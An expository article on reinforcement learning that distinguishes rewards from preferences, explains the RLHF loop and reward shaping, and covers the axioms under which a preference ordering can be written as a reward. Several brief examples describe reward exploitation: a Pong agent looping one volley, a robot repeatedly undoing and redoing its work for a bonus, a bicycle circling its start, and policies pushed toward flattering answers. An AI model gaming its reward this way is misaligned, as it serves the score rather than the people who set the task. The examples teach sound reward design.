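# Reward and preference: how they differ, and whether preferences are easier to state and to extend across tasks

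## Rewards, comparisons and how a system is trained on them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that grades what it did, and changes its behaviour to earn higher rewards. For decades, programmers wrote the rule that produced the reward. Since about 2011, and on a large scale since 2017, researchers have often started from a simpler kind of human judgment, in which a person looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. A judgment that one outcome is better than another is a preference, and training on preferences is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers trained ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude partly in this way.

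### A robot clearing a table

At each step, a robot clearing a table after dinner receives an observation from its cameras and joint sensors and responds with an action, such as closing its gripper or moving its arm a few centimetres to the left. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting that network. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run, which might end with a cleared table or a broken plate. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, such as two seconds of the arm reaching for a glass.

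The robot also receives a reward at each step. A reward function is a rule that assigns a reward to each situation and action. A programmer might write one that gives 1 for every item that reaches the sink, −5 for every item that breaks and 0 otherwise. Training aims for the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, rather than the largest reward for the next movement. A hasty run that delivers six items and breaks one has a return of 1. A slower run that delivers four and breaks nothing has a return of 4, so training makes the slower style more likely.

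Most systems give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a factor of 0.99 and a single reward of 1 on finishing. An agent that finishes in 15 steps gets 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84, so discounting favours finishing sooner. It also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. At a factor of 0 only the immediate reward counts, so a robot rewarded only when the table is bare has no reason to pick up the first cup.

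### Order and size

With a reward of 1 for each delivered item and −5 for each broken one, five deliveries make up for one breakage. The rewards therefore give cardinal information, about how much outcomes differ, as well as ordinal information, about their order alone.

A bicycle race lasting several days produces both ordinal and cardinal results. Each day's finishing places are ordinal because they stay the same whether the winner was ahead by a second or by ten minutes. The finishing times are cardinal. Suppose one rider comes first and then third, while another comes second on both days. Their places don't determine which of them is ahead overall, but adding up each rider's times does.

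A return is a sum of rewards, so it needs cardinal rewards. A single preference is only ordinal. Someone who prefers a slow run to a hasty one has ranked the two without indicating how much better the slow one is. Any method that trains on comparisons (labels recording which of two options a person prefers) and then adds up rewards therefore needs a way to determine the sizes of those rewards.

### Training on comparisons

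It is hard to write a reward function for clearing a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, opens with a similar example. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, which register pixels and joint angles but don't directly measure whether the table is clean. A programmer can write a simple rule that roughly fits, but the robot may then score well on the rule without doing what anyone wanted. Having a person give every reward is impractical because training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead trained a second network to predict the person's judgments. This method, the RLHF loop, has three steps.

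Training starts with collecting comparisons. The robot acts under its current policy, and software picks out pairs of short clips of its behavior. A person watches the two clips, each a second or two long, and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the software drops it. In the 2017 work, contractors averaged three to five seconds per pair. The researchers trained several predictors side by side and showed people the pairs on which those predictors disagreed most.

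The next step is to train the reward model, a network that takes an observation and an action and outputs a reward. For each labelled pair, the software adds up the model's rewards over each clip and adjusts the network so that the clip the person preferred tends to get the larger total. This fitting determines the sizes of the rewards. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person picking one clip depends on the difference between the two totals.

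The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward comes from the reward model instead of a programmer. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

The cycle must then repeat, because a better policy produces behaviour that the reward model was not trained on. When the researchers gathered comparisons only at the beginning, one agent playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

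### The same loop for a language model

For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and the options are two responses to it. Each word or word fragment the model produces is technically an action, and the finished response is the trajectory. But in the standard set-up, the reward model gives one number for the whole response, so reward and return are the same.

Developers begin with a model already trained on a large amount of text and on example answers written by people. An annotator then reads two of its responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert's chapter in an online textbook on RLHF, shows why such comparisons are useful. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. No fact settles which poem is better, as one would for a question about who is president, but a reader can still choose between them. The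 choice is only relative, so the chosen response need not be correct, as Lambert notes in a companion chapter, *Preference Data*. Both responses may be wrong, in which case the label records which was less wrong.

Many annotators compare two options on a scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", rather than just choosing A or B. The scale still records a preference between the two options, whereas a rating scores one option by itself, such as four out of five for a single poem. Early work at Anthropic used eight levels of preference but reduced them to a binary label for training, so the reward model was not trained on how much better annotators thought one answer was.

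The remaining steps carry over from the robot example. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Comparisons again help most when they cover what the current model produces, so developers collect new ones as training proceeds. This is expensive, and Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000.

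### How the field came to comparisons

Reinforcement learning took the word "reward" from psychology experiments on how animals learn. Much of its mathematics came from control engineering, where the goal is usually something an engineer can measure, such as the energy a machine uses. Its best-known successes came in games, which already have a score. For a long time, researchers mostly worked in settings like these, where someone can write down the reward function.

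Preference-based reinforcement learning emerged at a 2011 machine learning conference in Athens. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) tested their method on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. The robot demonstrated a candidate policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, the software used the ranking to estimate the return of policies, and the robot used that estimate to build new candidates. RLHF follows a recognisably similar loop. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), from the same conference, was presented as a first step towards combining reinforcement learning with the study of preferences.

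The motive for training systems on comparisons was practical. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) observed in *APRIL* that an expert can hardly write a reward function for a swarm of robots or demonstrate the behaviour by hand, but can often still rank what the robots do. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) added in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the designer of a reward function has to consider how it affects the progress of learning as well as the final behaviour, a difficulty that outsiders tend to miss.

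These early systems handled small tasks with about four degrees of freedom, and researchers hand-coded the features that the reward could depend on. The 2017 work extended the method to deep networks, Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. People also compared short clips instead of whole trajectories, which let them make about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much time. OpenAI then applied the method to continuing and summarising text, and in 2022 to InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

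### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. When a program can check the answer, developers use it to assign the reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For its Nemotron 3.5 Super model, NVIDIA used 2,847 programming problems from past competitions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how software compiles and runs each solution, then gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Programmers write this kind of reward function themselves, much as they did for earlier systems.

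*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that checking an answer does not by itself settle what to reward or how much. This is true even when the checker is exact. When NVIDIA's engineers trained a model on questions about videos, they multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls from 1.0 to a minimum they chose, 0.95, as the reasoning gets longer.

For open-ended tasks, many developers now use rubrics. A rubric is a list of written criteria for one prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward, which is to score the response on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Suppose the prompt asks for a letter requesting a refund, and the rubric gives weight 2 to stating the order number, 1 to politeness and 1 to brevity. A polite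 but long letter that states the order number gets 3 out of 4. Another language model usually does the scoring. By November 2026, training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards was a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

Developers disagree about how much of the older method to keep. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the least. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for tasks that are hard to check, it replaced the conventional reward model with rubrics and a generative reward model, which is a language model that judges responses by reasoning about them. The judge is the same model that is being trained, and the company says it needs only a small set of human annotations. NVIDIA kept more. It runs automatic checkers and RLHF side by side and sends each sample to whichever suits it. For general chat, it collected new preference data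 and had a generative reward model compare every response with a fixed answer from another company's model, averaging scores over the criteria of a rubric. Earlier in the year, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) instead compared every pair of responses to a prompt. Anthropic also still uses human comparisons. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers.

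Lambert reports that common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information, though some datasets turn ratings into pairs by matching a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. There is no public information on how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other models.

### Three claims about preferences

Nearly all these methods end up training the system on a numerical reward. The main exception is direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. The case for preferences is therefore mostly about where the reward should come from, and it combines three claims that need to be tested separately.

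One claim is that preferences are better defined than rewards. To reward the table-clearing robot, a programmer has to decide how many delivered cups are worth one broken plate, and two sensible programmers will pick different figures. Judging which of two runs went better seems to need no such figure, and the claim is that this question has a definite answer even when the right reward does not. The claim could be false even if comparing is easy, since a person might quickly and confidently prefer run A to run B, B to C, and C to A.

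Preferences are also said to be easier to state, but the literature compares them with two different alternatives. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) contrasts comparing trajectories with writing a numeric reward function, which takes an expert a lot of hand-tuning. The 2017 researchers contrasted comparing clips with scoring them, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the other, because someone who could never write a reward function for clearing a table might still rate clips of it quite well.

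The remaining claim is that preferences are easier to extend to new tasks. This is plausible for the procedure of collecting comparisons, since a person can compare two clips of a robot folding laundry as easily as two clips of it clearing a table. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference-based reward models as broadly applicable, and contrasts them with checkers, which need outcomes that a program can verify. But collecting new comparisons for every task is slow and expensive. A stronger version of the claim is that a reward model trained on comparisons of table clearing will also give sensible rewards for folding laundry, without any new comparisons.

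## What a reward is, what a preference is, and how they differ

Researchers often use "reward" and "preference" interchangeably. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for instance, describes a way to infer an agent's "preferences" from its behaviour, and the method estimates the agent's reward function. This is often harmless, but asking whether preferences are better defined than rewards, or easier to state, only makes sense if the two are different things.

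### Two definitions

A reward function r(s, a) gives a real number for each situation s and action a. For the table-clearing robot, r(holding a cup over the sink, open the gripper) might be 1. Some versions also depend on the situation s′ that the action leads to, which matters when the same action can end well or badly. The number can come from almost anywhere, since the theory only requires rewards to stay within some bound (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009, *Where Do Rewards Come From?*).

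A preference is a relation between two outcomes. Logicians usually start from "at least as good as", written x ≽ y, and define the other relations from it. Someone strictly prefers x to y if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x doesn't. If both hold, the person is indifferent. If neither holds, the person hasn't ranked the two outcomes, which is different from ranking them equally. A preference ordering ranks every pair of outcomes under consideration, without cycles.

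The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. This means a judgment about value rather than fact, made by a person or group comparing two items. A reward can be assigned to a single item, and it doesn't have to be anyone's opinion.

A preference can compare whole runs of behaviour or gambles between runs. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over probability distributions on histories. Their definition doesn't refer to the environment, so a person can prefer that a robot clear the table in one second even though no robot could.

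### A single step against a whole outcome

A reward function scores one step at a time, while people usually judge a whole run. Comparing the two requires adding up the run's rewards, discounted over time, to get its return. For two runs that begin in the same situation, a given reward function and discount factor rank run A at least as high as run B exactly when A's return is at least as large. Gambles over runs are ranked by expected return.

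*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. This order is uncontroversial. But a car with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, even though most people would rather leave the car parked.

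The four options make six pairs, and the reward function agrees with the person on five of them. Muslimani and colleagues score this by subtracting disagreements from agreements and dividing by the number of pairs (with an adjustment for ties), which gives 4/6, or about 0.67. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses an all-or-nothing standard, in which a reward function is human-aligned if it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. Both standards judge the reward function by whether it matches the person's ordering.

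### The designer and the agent

The car example involves two parties. One has opinions about drives, and the other receives numbers.

Singh and colleagues formalized this separation. In their framework, a fitness function F assigns one score to an agent's entire history. The agent never receives that score and learns instead from a separate reward function, which gives it a number at every step. The best reward function is the one whose agents achieve the highest average fitness across the environments they might face. They had evolution in mind, with reproductive success as the fitness and pleasure or pain as the reward, but the framework also applies to an engineer and a robot.

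*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment to separate a task from the reward used to convey it. Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent who maximises whatever reward he gets. She has to define the task, then find a signal that will get Bob to do it. The paper treats reward as an answer to the second problem only. It considers three ways to define the task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories.

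Rankings are worth including because identifying the best behaviour doesn't show how the others compare. In a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another, "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour. But it doesn't distinguish between an agent that walks into the fire and one that never leaves its starting square, a difference Alice surely cares about.

Alice may also know things that Bob can't perceive. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by defining the designer's preferences over the designer's own observations, which can include more than the agent's. For example, a person might see that a cup has rolled under the table, out of view of the robot's camera, and rate the run lower because of it.

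One could object that all this is only a matter of words, since a designer's preferences can often be written as a reward function too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) does exactly that. It represents the designer's preferences by a function r*, and has the agent optimise a different function, r̂, that only approximates r*. But the notation keeps the two roles apart. No system ever receives r* as a training signal, and the trouble that the paper studies comes from the gap between r* and r̂. (Some orderings can't be written as a reward function of the usual kind at all, which is a separate problem.)

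### Why the best teacher may misstate the goal

A preference only has to rank options, while a reward is also meant to help an agent learn efficiently. Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Sorg, describe this as leaving "bread crumbs" for the agent. Ranking options and helping the agent learn can conflict.

Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulated animal on a 6 × 6 grid. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. Eating stops hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to the animal's fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

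The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many did better than any function based on fitness alone, including the obvious one that rewards the animal for not being hungry, which is exactly what fitness measures. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. With that small extra penalty for thirst, the animal learned to go back and forth between food and water. Functions that made it too rewarding to avoid thirst produced animals that didn't eat often enough.

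The winning reward function misstates the goal. Without discounting, 100 steps of hunger give a total reward of −5 with thirst and −1 without it, although fitness is zero in both cases. The function also gives 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, and nobody would describe what they wanted that way.

In another experiment, animals lived for 20,000 steps, and food appeared, hidden in boxes, only in the second half. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes, so animals trained on it practised during the first half and could eat as soon as food arrived. Animals trained on fitness alone had to start learning at step 10,000.

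The advantage comes from the learner's limits. The learning algorithm in these experiments eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it gets, so an animal with unlimited time would need hints much less. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) makes the general point that when agents are limited in their ability to achieve goals, the designer can gain by giving them goals different from the designer's own.

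That rule is risky in practice. Singh and colleagues could test every candidate against a known fitness function on a tiny grid, but an engineer usually has no such function. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them. If hints are needed, Knox recommends writing the reward function for the goal first and adding the hints separately.

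### Many rewards, one ordering

There is a way to add hints without changing the ranking of runs. It works because many different reward functions produce the same ordering.

The simplest case is multiplying every reward by a positive number c. The return G is a sum of discounted rewards, so it is also multiplied by c, and the ranking of runs by return doesn't change. A reward of 4 therefore has meaning only in relation to the other rewards.

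Adding a constant to every reward usually isn't harmless, because longer trajectories collect the constant more times. Knox notes that the shift is safe if all possible trajectories from each situation have the same length, a condition that most tasks ending on success or failure don't meet.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much more useful change, potential-based shaping. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each situation, rather like height on a hillside. Every step from s to s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole run, the extras add up to

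[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). If the run ends, this requires the final situation to have zero potential, while in an endless run discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero. The new return is G − Φ(s₀), so all runs from the same start have the same amount subtracted and their order doesn't change.

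Suppose a robot is clearing a table that can be in one of three states: full, half-cleared or clear. The run ends when the table is clear, and the discount factor is 0.9. Moving from full to half-cleared gives a reward of 0, and moving from half-cleared to clear gives 10. The robot can also sweep everything off a full table in one go, which breaks a plate and gives a reward of 4. Waiting at a full table or putting dishes back on a half-cleared one gives 0.

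Let the potential be 2 for full, 5 for half-cleared and 0 for clear. The first useful move now earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and the second earns 10 + 0 − 5 = 5. The sweep earns 4 − 2 = 2, waiting earns 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, and putting dishes back earns 1.8 − 5 = −3.2. The last column of the table below shows a cruder hint, which is a bonus of 3 for every move from full to half-cleared.

| Run | Original return | Rewards doubled | Potential-based shaping | Bonus of 3 |
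|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: full, half, clear | 9 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Slow: waits one step, then steady | 8.1 | 16.2 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| Hasty: one sweep | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Endless: clears half, puts it back, repeats | 0 | 0 | −2 | 15.8 |

Doubling the rewards and shaping them with a potential both keep the runs in the same order. The crude bonus makes the endless run the best, because the robot can collect it again and again. Adding 2 to every reward would also put the endless run first, with 20 against 12.8 for the steady run. With a potential, the robot loses what it gained from the hint whenever it undoes its progress. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a real case in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

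A well-chosen potential can make the task much easier to learn. One choice is the best return available from each situation, which is 9 for a full table and 10 for a half-cleared one. Both correct moves then earn exactly 0, while the sweep earns −5, waiting earns −0.9 and putting dishes back earns −1.9. The robot could learn the task by looking only one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would hardly need to train the robot, so in practice people use rough estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with better initial guesses about how good each action is.

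The guarantee requires the runs to share a starting point. A run that begins with a half-cleared table and finishes clearing it has an original return of 10, ahead of the steady run's 9. After the shaping in the table above, its return is 5 and the steady run's is 7, so their order reverses. Muslimani and colleagues proved that a common distribution of starting situations is both sufficient and necessary for the ordering to survive every possible potential. Ng and colleagues studied the best policies rather than the full ranking. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), they showed that potential-based shaping is the only additive change that preserves the best policies however the environment behaves.

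How closely an ordering determines the reward function depends on what the ordering covers. If the reward for the hasty sweep rises from 4 to 6, the four runs in the table keep their order. But a coin flip between the steady run and the endless one, worth 4.5 on average, ranks above the sweep when the sweep is worth 4 and below it when the sweep is worth 6. So an ordering of gambles contains information about the size of rewards that an ordering of definite runs can lack. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a complete ordering of gambles over runs fixes the reward function except for positive scaling, shaping with a potential that is equal at all starting situations, and the rewards for steps the agent can never reach.

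### Four hard cases

If a chess win scores 1 and any other result scores 0, the expected return is the probability of winning, as Knox points out. The reward function then seems to contain nothing but the preference for winning. It contains more when a draw has its own score. If a player can take a certain draw or try a line that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses, the risky line is better when a draw scores 0.5, and the draw is better when it scores 0.7. Both scores fit the ranking of win, draw, loss, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which option the player should take. Even deciding who won can require a choice of rules. *The Reward Problem* (2024) notes that the developers of the Go program AlphaGo trained it with a rule set that gives every game a computable score, and that Go rule sets disagree in rare cases.

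A user who clicks a thumbs-up button evaluates one response without openly comparing it with another. By the definitions above, the click is a rating with two levels. It becomes a reward if the developer counts it as 1 and trains on it. As with other ratings, the developer can also turn it into a preference by pairing an approved response with a rejected one to the same prompt, provided that both users applied the same standard. But this doesn't rank two approved responses against each other. The Stanford entry describes attempts to define "good" through preference, for example as "better than something neutral", and these definitions likewise don't rank two good things.

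A trading program can take each day's profit as its reward, because money comes in amounts that add up over time. The profit exists whether or not anyone has judged it. The program's owner presumably prefers more profit to less, other things being equal, but also cares about the law and the firm's survival. The owner may also prefer a guaranteed $1 million to an even chance of $2.1 million or nothing, even though the gamble has a higher expected profit. Many outcomes also have no price. Abel and colleagues cite the difficulty of putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

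**A reward model's output.** Knox remarks that the "reward function" in RLHF isn't one in the usual sense. That is fair, since it scores whole responses and is learned from people's comparisons. Lambert describes it as compressing messy human judgments, made on many criteria, into a single number. That number is still a reward, because developers train the policy to maximise it. It isn't a preference, because in most cases no person has seen the response being scored. At best it predicts how people would compare that response with others, and training pushes the policy to maximise it even when the prediction is wrong.

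### Preference, desire, choice and welfare

In everyday speech, "preference" has several more meanings. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four: enjoying one thing more than another, judging it to be better, favouring it (as in a hiring policy), and choosing it. Hausman uses "total comparative evaluation" for a judgment that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, which is closest to what a developer wants from an annotator.

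Desire is the easiest to distinguish from preference. A preference compares at least two items, but a person can desire an apple without comparing it with anything.

Choice is harder to separate from preference, because the software records only the choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, with no mention of mental states. Some economists still hold a version of this view. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2024) defends the opposite view against several critics. A strong argument for Hausman's view is that people have preferences about outcomes they can't choose, such as which lottery prize they win.

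Choices can also be misleading evidence of preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest called Erna is offered the last apple or nothing, and politely takes nothing. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Someone who saw only the first choice would conclude that she would rather go without. An annotator's click may likewise reflect the written instructions, or a wish to get through the batch, as well as a view about which answer is better.

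Welfare means how well a person's life goes, and people often prefer things that don't improve their own welfare. Someone may prefer that a stranger recover from an illness, or that a promise be kept even if keeping it leaves them worse off. People can also prefer something because they are misinformed. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* discusses the more modest view that preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for people under certain conditions, including that they are good judges of it. A user who always picks the more flattering of two answers has a clear preference, but a system trained on it may not benefit that user.

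## When a preference ordering can be written as a reward

Some preference orderings match no reward function of the usual kind. This is a problem for the reward hypothesis, which underlies much of reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives.

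The hypothesis is easy to satisfy if the goal is one fixed way of behaving. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, a programmer can give +1 whenever the agent takes the right action and −1 whenever it doesn't. But people also care about how failures compare, as with the agent that walks into the fire and the one that never leaves its starting square. The hypothesis is therefore more interesting as a claim about whole rankings. Bowling and colleagues worked out that it holds for the rankings that meet five conditions, four of which date from the 1940s.

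### Four axioms and a utility

The older conditions, from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concern preferences between gambles. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a gamble in which that outcome has probability 1.

Completeness means that, for any two gambles, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having no view on how an apple compares with a banana violates completeness, but being equally happy with either doesn't. Transitivity means that if a steady run is at least as good as a slow one, and the slow one is at least as good as a hasty one, then the steady run is at least as good as the hasty one.

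Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and is choosing between two coins with the same chance of landing heads. Both coins give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Independence requires the person to pick the apple coin, however small the chance of heads. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend this by imagining that the coin has already been tossed but nobody has seen the result. The choice makes no difference if the coin landed tails, and the apple coin is better if it landed heads.

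Continuity requires that if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, then some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as getting a banana for sure. This rules out outcomes that are infinitely good or bad.

By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a number. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

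The proof constructs the utilities by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Continuity guarantees that any outcome in between is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with some probability p and the worst otherwise, and p is that outcome's utility. Independence then allows each outcome in a complicated gamble to be replaced with its equivalent best-or-worst gamble, so every gamble can be reduced to one overall probability of the best outcome.

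### What gambles reveal

Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer a clear table (A) to a half-cleared one (B), and B to a pile of broken plates (C). Ana's utilities for the three are 10, 6 and 0, and Ben's are 10, 2 and 0. They rank every pair of definite outcomes the same way, so these comparisons can't distinguish Ana's utilities from Ben's.

An even gamble between A and C can distinguish Ana's preferences from Ben's. The gamble has an expected utility of 5 for both of them. Ana prefers B, the half-cleared table, which she values at 6, while Ben values B at only 2 and prefers the gamble. Varying the odds shows how much they differ, since Ana needs a 60% chance of the clear table for the gamble to be as good as B, and Ben needs only 20%.

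These answers don't depend on the units. Tripling Ana's utilities and adding 7 gives 37, 25 and 7. The gamble is then worth 22, still less than 25.

Gambles can also compare differences. If A beats B by exactly as much as C beats D, then an even gamble between A and D is exactly as good as one between B and C. (Annotators usually compare definite clips or answers instead of gambles, and a later section looks at what that leaves out.)

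### From whole runs to single steps

The theorem assigns a utility to a whole run, but a reinforcement learning system needs a reward at each step. Setting each reward to the change in utility since the previous step always works. If the run had a utility of 6 and the latest step raises it to 10, the reward for that step is 4. But the change can depend on everything that happened before, so calculating it may require a complete memory of the run. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

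Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, that makes a Markov reward possible. Let t be a step, and let A and B be two ways for things to continue. The axiom says, in effect, that taking step t first multiplies the difference between A and B by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

An axiom about preferences can't refer to utilities, so the condition is restated using gambles. The axiom requires the person to be indifferent between two gambles. The first gives "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The second gives "t, then B" with the same probability and A otherwise.

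For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.5, two continuations are worth 10 and 6, and a waiting step costs 1. After waiting, the continuations are worth −1 + 5 = 4 and −1 + 3 = 2. A two-thirds chance of 4 with a one-third chance of 6 is worth 14/3, and so is a two-thirds chance of 2 with a one-third chance of 10.

A step can therefore shrink all the differences between what might follow it by the same factor, or erase them, but it can never reverse them.

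To derive the reward, let B be the empty run, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. The equation becomes u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). If u(t) is the reward for step t, the utility of a run is its first reward plus the discounted utility of the rest, which is the run's return.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when some Markov reward, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step, ranks every gamble the same way. They also formalised the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. The preferences also determine the discount factor, so the engineer can't choose it.

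### Pitis's cliff, and two ways to forget the past

Most systems use a single fixed discount factor. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) showed that such a factor cannot represent some preferences that seem reasonable. In its example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

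Suppose someone on the middle path values jumping down immediately at 80 and jumping after one more step at 70. From the high path, heading straight down is worth 70, or 60 after one more step. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the reward for each step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 on the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 on the high path. Walking forever is then worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path, which wrongly ranks the middle path higher. With these figures, the middle path is worth 10 more at every fixed discount factor below 1.

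Letting the factor vary solves this. If a step along the middle path earns a reward of 0 with a factor of 0.875, and a step along the high path earns a reward of 25 with a factor of 0.5, all the values are correct.

Pitis also proved that, for any fixed discount factor below 1, some reward function ranks the best policy first. But that function may misrank the other policies, so an agent that never finds the best one may be rewarded more for the worse of two mediocre policies.

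Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result with fewer assumptions. Under their memorylessness axiom, what has already happened doesn't affect how a person compares possible futures. Together with the four older axioms, this implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1, so the utility of a run is the sum of its rewards. They also consider goals where only the end result matters, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not gymnastics. For these goals, the utility of a run is the potential of its last situation minus that of its first, much like the shaping hints in the previous section.

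| Work | What the preferences compare | Added to the four axioms | What each step contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Starting situations paired with policies | Three axioms, and an assumption that the past doesn't matter | A reward and a discount factor, which can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Gambles over finite runs | Memorylessness, or the stronger additivity | A reward and a positive multiplier, or a reward alone |
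| Bowling and colleagues | Gambles over finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | A reward and a discount factor from 0 to 1 |

Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom if discount factors above 1 are allowed, and that additivity is equivalent to the axiom with a discount factor of exactly 1.

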